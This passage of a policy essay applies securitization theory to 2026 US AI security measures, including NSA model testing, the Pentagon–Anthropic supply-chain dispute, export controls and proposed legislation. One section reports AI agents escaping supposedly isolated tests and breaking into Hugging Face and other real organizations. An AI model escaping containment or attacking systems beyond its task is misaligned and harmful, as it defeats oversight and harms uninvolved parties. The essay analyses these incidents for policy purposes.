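Participation is voluntary under the order, and developers can then take part in three ways. They can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to use it early. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, rather than before its public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers stay out, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

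The final part of section 3 provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to require one, but Congress could still pass a law that does, and officials could look for authority in an older law.

The order moved influence from civilian officials to intelligence officials. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had given NIST access to major new models before and after their release. Under the new order, the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only a consultant on the testing process. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that this detail was missing from an earlier draft. Tech Policy Press lists the secret benchmarks and the NSA director's final say among the order's gaps in transparency and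 accountability. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether the director applies it equally to every company.

On 5 June Trump signed a national-security memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to help companies protect their data centres. It also requires the systems that agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable.

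### Coercive laws and AI developers

American officials have used or threatened to use three kinds of security law against AI developers. The oldest is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used it to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. He did not order companies to build or withhold anything. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

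The Defense Production Act came up again on 24 February 2026, in a dispute over Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

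Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, saying the company's "selfishness" put American lives at risk. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

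Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the first designation was unlawful and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's justification as a single four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had also abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude after the military had installed it. The judge thought the officials' behaviour was inconsistent with real fear, because Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and his department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

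On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different outcome mainly to the wording of the laws. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, while the second covers "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, because it had once refused to answer researchers at another agency. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic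 PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.

In May the government's lawyer argued that the Pentagon had used the designation instead of a gentler measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The appeals court accepted that no gentler measure was reasonably available. The California judge, however, found no urgency that could excuse the Pentagon from giving Anthropic a hearing first.

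Export control is the third kind of law. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes this as the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

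David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find. Outsiders could not settle the question because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the order fitted the regulations, since it covered whole models instead of particular dangerous outputs.

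On 30 June Lutnick announced that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the controls. He said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block an unacceptably dangerous model, but only after an independent assessment and with protection against favouritism. Rozenshtein doubts that Amodei meant an unexplained letter to one company.

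### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, he also asked officials to propose a legal definition of the new term. The name makes the technology sound more powerful, although Trump denies that it is as dangerous as its makers fear.

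The same day, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord in which the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities, hire outside auditors, and try to prevent their systems from hacking other people's computers. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In early December the companies met officials to discuss the next steps. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies agreed to have internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and that an independent committee will meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping the accord.

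On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton, the intelligence director, to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States ahead. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office, so it is not purely a security body. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what part the government should play in overseeing AI. It will also review how agencies learn about AI-related hacks and how they could respond better with their existing powers.

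Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton would also run the White House's cybersecurity office until the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee. The NSA director must consult the head of that office, among other officials, before designating a covered frontier model. Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, is therefore for now also one of the few people outside the NSA entitled to advise on its decision.

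### Classifying the steps

| Step | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China, October 2022 | Accepted securitization | Officials restricted a lawful trade in the name of a strategic threat, and Congress supported them; later sales suggest that belief in the threat had limits |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Securitizing move | It concerned humanity's survival, but no government adopted exceptional measures in response |
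| Biden's reporting requirement, October 2023 | Ordinary policy | It rested on a security law but only made companies supply information |
| China's mobilization, in Zeng's account | Securitizing move | The government presented AI as a security matter, but incentives could explain the response |
| British institute's new name, February 2025 | Routine practice | Staff worked more closely with police and defence officials, without new powers |
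| American institute's new name, June 2025 | Ordinary policy | A new government changed an office's priorities and kept its tests voluntary |
| Supply-chain designations, early 2026 | Securitizing move | Officials cited danger to troops and took severe measures, but two courts disagreed about them |
| Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11, June 2026 | Routine practice | Intelligence and defence agencies gained regular work on AI without declaring an emergency |
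| Export-control letter, June 2026 | Securitizing move | Officials cited a cyber weapon to justify an unprecedented restriction, but no known audience outside the government accepted the claim |
| Order and accord, September 2026 | Ordinary policy | They changed official vocabulary and recorded voluntary promises |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Routine practice | An intelligence official coordinates existing powers |

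Executive Order 14409 could also count as ordinary policy, since participation is voluntary. But it can be called routine practice because it gives an intelligence agency a continuing role in judging commercial products by a standard the public cannot see. The Paris School looks for this kind of change, which a Copenhagen researcher would probably miss.

The supply-chain designations are harder to classify. Trump and Hegseth objected that a company could limit how soldiers used Claude, not that Claude was too powerful, so they were presenting the supplier as the threat rather than the technology. The appeals court's ruling is weak evidence that anyone accepted the claim, because the judges asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour. Yet the majority found that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the law required, and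 treated this as a harmless error. Of these episodes, that comes closest to the rule-breaking the Copenhagen School describes.

Under Rita Floyd's version of the theory, which does not require an audience, the designations and the export-control letter would count as successful securitizations. The 1998 version requires an audience's acceptance, and Congress did not vote on either measure. Anthropic obeyed the letter within hours but disputed the danger, so its compliance does not count as acceptance.

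## Whether AI security powers will expand and resist reversal

The Commerce Department withdrew its export controls on Anthropic's models after eighteen days. The scheme in Executive Order 14409 for testing how well AI models can hack may last much longer, because the order's text in the Federal Register sets no end date and the National Security Agency (NSA) can add more models without new powers.

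### Why the powers could grow

The danger behind the scheme has no obvious end. Covid-19 became less deadly, but few expect software flaws, or the people who exploit them, to fade in the same way. An official who ended the tests would also risk blame for the next big attack.

The scheme could also grow as AI improves, without anyone deciding to expand it. Suppose the NSA sets its threshold at a score that only two models reach in 2026. If the threshold stays there as models improve, twenty might reach it by 2028, some of them from small companies. The NSA could keep raising the threshold, but it would stop checking models it had considered dangerous a year earlier. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that several developers have already introduced models with abilities like those of Mythos, which Anthropic at first withheld from the public.

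Outsiders would find it hard to notice if these powers changed. The White House finished the rules for its testing scheme in August but had not published them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the rules published, and that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview given to big companies. A developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot prevent it from being labeled. The NSA assesses models whether or not their makers take part, and it need not tell them the result (Breaking Defense, 2026).

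Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. This criticism is fair, though Congress can still demand secret briefings or ask the GAO for an audit. Public reporting may also have shrunk elsewhere. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian testing office, had orders to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

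The NSA has a further interest in these models because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American military ones. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. The *New York Times* later reported, according to Defense One, that the NSA was testing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. So the agency that decides whether a model's hacking ability is dangerous also wants to use that ability. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the related objection that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

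In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." The White House had told intelligence agencies to adopt the best models quickly, so he may have meant buying ordinary access to use them, though the remark also sounds like a bid for a larger mission. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) mentions a reported quarrel between spy agencies and the Commerce Department over who should test models. That quarrel is better evidence of the competition between agencies that Bigo described.

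Security officials are also taking on a wider range of subjects. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads discussions on domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). His Super Intelligence Force will examine risks to banking, energy, transport, farming and water, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. For now, the force can only study these subjects and make recommendations.

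### What has held them back

The AI testing scheme was scaled back before Trump signed the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft made the scheme mandatory and that a later draft gave the government 90 days with each model, rather than the final 30. The signed order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a licensing system.

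The White House then exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the day it told developers about the exemption, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exemption suggests that security officials are not getting everything they want, because open-weight models are the hardest to recall.

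Officials don't always exaggerate AI threats. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the NSA urged immediate action on cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. But the White House said the companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

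Large AI companies can also afford to fight in court, as Anthropic has done with mixed results. But a company that watched Anthropic lose its newest products for more than two weeks may feel less free to decline a "voluntary" arrangement. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government could use its say over early access against companies it was in conflict with. Hashim and colleagues go further, calling the administration's current approach de facto licensing. The order's text contradicts them, but outsiders cannot easily check what happens in practice because Kosiba would not say which companies were taking part.

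Congress is now the most likely source of larger powers. In September, Stan (2026) described one draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which would also override state AI laws. The table shows some other proposals reported by Hashim and colleagues, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

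| Proposal | Who would judge the model | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Compulsory review before release, covering weapons as well as hacking |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Orders to slow or shut down a system after an incident |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator, using independent testers | A licence before release |
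| FRONTIER Act, revised | A Commerce regulator, using independent testers | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | A Commerce regulator, with its own testers inside companies | Blocking release and limiting how fast abilities grow |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Halting a model that poses a near-term risk of very large harm |

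Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats will still be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto.

Only the first of these proposals would put the NSA at the centre of a compulsory system. Most of the others would strengthen the Commerce Department, a civilian body, after a public debate. Any of them would give the government more power over companies, but a licensing law that Congress debates and courts can review belongs to normal politics. Forecasts should therefore separate growth in government power over AI from growth in the power of security agencies.

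### Security as an argument against regulation

Politicians also use security language to prevent new government powers. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the United States would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google, on similar grounds, asked for federal law to override them. Abiri sees a comparable pattern in China, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

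The belief makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and the extra speed is worth more to national security than the protection lost. Abiri rejects all three claims. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Giving up lasting protections for such a brief lead seems foolish, but a nervous government could respond to the same figures by trying to develop AI even faster.

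His case against the second is weaker because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, as he acknowledges, and a carmaker may have years to adapt to a new emissions limit. Whether the third holds depends on the rule. Requiring laboratories that make DNA to screen their orders would cost AI developers almost nothing and could stop a terrorist, while a slow licensing process might delay developers by months.

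Abiri gives clearer evidence that people use security arguments against regulation than that those arguments work. Companies would probably oppose expensive rules even without them. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned of losing to China, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but it never became law. Trump's order is stronger evidence that the arguments work. According to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, he put off a signing planned for 21 May 2026 because he did not want to impede the American lead over China. The order he signed in June was weaker than the earlier drafts.

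This complicates securitization theory, in which a claim about survival frees officials from the rules that bind them. Here the claim helps companies avoid new rules, and declining to pass a law is not exceptional for a legislature. Yet the same fear of China led to chip controls and contributed to the spread of AI work in intelligence agencies, which can gain influence while public regulation stays weak. The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), a conservative essay by Stephen Pimentel, criticizes this combination in an order presented as rejecting regulation that moves decisions from an open civilian agency to a secretive one.

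Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, think security language has also lowered the accepted standard of safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later developed methods for measuring risk. Starr thought engineers should estimate a danger and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a much lower target for designers.

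Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over the second job, using an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify rapid adoption. They also say these groups borrow terms such as "red-teaming" from older fields and loosen their meaning, so that a system can look well tested without meeting any agreed limit. If the armed forces rely on such a system, an enemy can exploit its failures, and rapid adoption will have damaged the national security it was meant to improve.

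Their history portrays the nuclear age too favorably. In December 1949, operators of the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released radioactive iodine over Washington State, and the public didn't learn of it until 1986. The dispute over Claude also fits their conclusion better than their explanation, because the Pentagon, not the company, pressed for a lower standard. To show that standards have fallen, a researcher would need to find military AI systems that officials approved even though the systems failed the Pentagon's existing safety rules.

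### Threats to all humanity

People who warn about extinction call for a response larger than any one government can provide. In their 2009 article *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations*, Buzan and Wæver examined securitization above the level of the state. A macrosecuritization has the usual threat and remedy, but its referent object may be a civilization, a universal religion or all humanity, and it brings many smaller securitizations together under it. Their main example was the Cold War. Each side claimed to defend a way of life that suited everyone, and governments around the world presented their local fears as part of that conflict. Buzan and Wæver called such a set of connected securitizations a constellation.

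They also discussed physical dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change, which can threaten people regardless of their beliefs. Claims about these dangers have seldom organized world politics as the Cold War did. States and nations are easier to securitize because a rival gives their members a strong sense of "we". Humanity has no such rival, and no office entitles anyone to speak for it.

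In his 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act against threats that could destroy everyone. He concluded that success depends on agreement among the great powers. When these powers are rivals, their leaders are more easily persuaded that a rival may master a dangerous technology first, which calls for speed, than that the technology threatens humanity, which calls for restraint by everyone.

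The atomic bomb illustrates the problem. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work. He called the decision a choice between "the quick and the dead". But the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

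The great powers have sometimes agreed to limits. They signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked far better. Governments negotiated it largely as environmental policy, so a danger to everyone can get an effective response without securitization. Substitutes for the chemicals were also becoming available, and giving them up did not weaken any country's military position. This makes it hard to tell how much great-power rivalry matters and how much depends on what countries must give up. In this respect, AI is more like nuclear weapons than ozone-depleting chemicals, because governments expect a large advantage from having it.

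If Sears is right, people who warn of extinction should worry more about too little response than too much. The 2023 extinction statement led to no exceptional measures, whereas the argument about China led to chip controls. Governments might also accept that AI is extremely dangerous and respond by trying to control it before their rivals do. Trump said in September 2026 that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, although American officials had announced a dialogue and an incident channel with China days earlier. Campaigners who use national-security language to get attention face a version of the dilemma Elbe described for AIDS, since governments may respond with a remedy the campaigners think makes the danger worse.

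### Whether the 2026 incidents justify emergency powers

In Floyd's theory of just securitization, emergency measures first require a real existential threat. The best evidence so far of such a threat from AI comes from agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that summer that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests.

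These incidents are good evidence that agents can escape the limits of a test and attack real targets that nobody chose for them. They are much weaker evidence of a threat to a nation's survival, let alone humanity's. OpenAI's engineers had prompted the agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. The law firm Baker Botts noted in November that no incident disclosed by the leading companies had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Later incidents could do more harm, especially while the systems are improving. But the incidents so far do not meet Floyd's first criterion on their own, and ordinary law can deal with a serious computer break-in. Evidence that agents could disable a country's hospitals or water supply, and that its defences would fail, would come much closer to meeting that criterion.

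Floyd also requires that measures be likely to work against the threat that justified them. Broadband Breakfast points out that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The NSA's scheme might have missed it too, because agents can escape during training or internal tests, long before a developer would offer the government access. Rules for how companies isolate their own experiments would address this danger better. The companies that signed the September accord have promised to announce a process for such controls by the end of December, so a gentler option is still available.

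### Safeguards and their record

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power, but they may then make it permanent. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, it set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. The other two lapsed in March 2020, when politicians could not agree on another renewal. An approaching expiry date also helped force the 2015 vote on the bulk collection of phone records, but by then Edward Snowden had revealed the program to the public.

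Legislative renewal works better when a power ends unless legislators vote to keep it. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress must instead vote to end an emergency it opposes. The Act originally let both houses do this without the president's approval. After a Supreme Court ruling on similar arrangements in 1983, Congress changed the law so that the president could veto such a vote. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

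Civilian control does not guarantee independence. In 1946 Congress gave nuclear energy to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead of the army, but the commission kept many secrets and later had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because of that conflict. The NSA has a similar conflict today because it both uses and judges AI models. The Commerce Department could develop one, since it also promotes American exports. Liu suggests using research centres such as MITRE as outside assessors because they do not depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on government agencies, including the Pentagon, so officials could pressure them more easily than companies could.

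The NSA has some experience with published criteria. When it finds a flaw in widely used software, officials from several agencies decide whether to warn the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. In November 2017 the White House published the factors they consider. People outside government can now argue about those factors, but they still cannot check most decisions. According to a later report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but the report did not include how many it had kept. Publishing the AI testing rules in the same way would be a modest improvement, and officials could do it without releasing the test questions.

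Written limits on how agencies use data have often failed when nothing else enforced them. The EU created the Eurodac fingerprint database for asylum cases and later gave police access to it. In the United States, a court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of communications collected under a foreign intelligence law. After those searches, the FBI changed its software so that agents no longer searched this material by default, and it added other checks. Searches for information about Americans fell from about three million in one year to under 60,000 two years later.

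Executive Order 14409 calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but it does not itself forbid the NSA from taking a model submitted for testing and using it in the agency's own operations. A ban would have to appear in the unpublished rules or in agreements with the companies. The ban would be more convincing if an inspector outside the NSA could read the agency's logs and publish a yearly count of violations.

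### Signs of expansion or restraint

By the end of 2028, readers should be able to judge the forecast that security agencies' powers over AI will grow and resist reversal. The table lists evidence that would support or weaken it.

| What to watch | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects of NSA testing | Tests spread from hacking to biology, persuasion or general ability | Tests stay with hacking, or move to a civilian agency |
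| Freedom to refuse | Developers need NSA approval, by law or in practice | A developer declines, releases its model and suffers no penalty |
| The threshold | Ever more models qualify, including ones that many countries already have | The NSA removes models from the list as defences improve |
| Public information | The rules stay secret and CAISI publishes little | Officials publish the rules and a yearly count of covered models |
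| Money and staff | Budgets rise even after quiet years | Budgets fall when incidents do |
| Use of submitted models | Models sent for testing end up in intelligence operations | Binding rules forbid this, and an outside inspector finds few breaches |

Growth alone would not confirm the forecast. If AI agents caused ten times as many serious break-ins in 2028 as in 2026, a larger testing office would be a sensible response. A researcher would have to check whether the office shrank when break-ins fell, and should also record who proposed each new power and when, as with MI5 and Frontex.

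An early test will come around the start of February 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force should finish its report. Under its charter, the force will reportedly consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement could serve public regulation if the companies' reports go to a civilian regulator that publishes summaries, or intelligence work if they go to an agency that keeps them secret.
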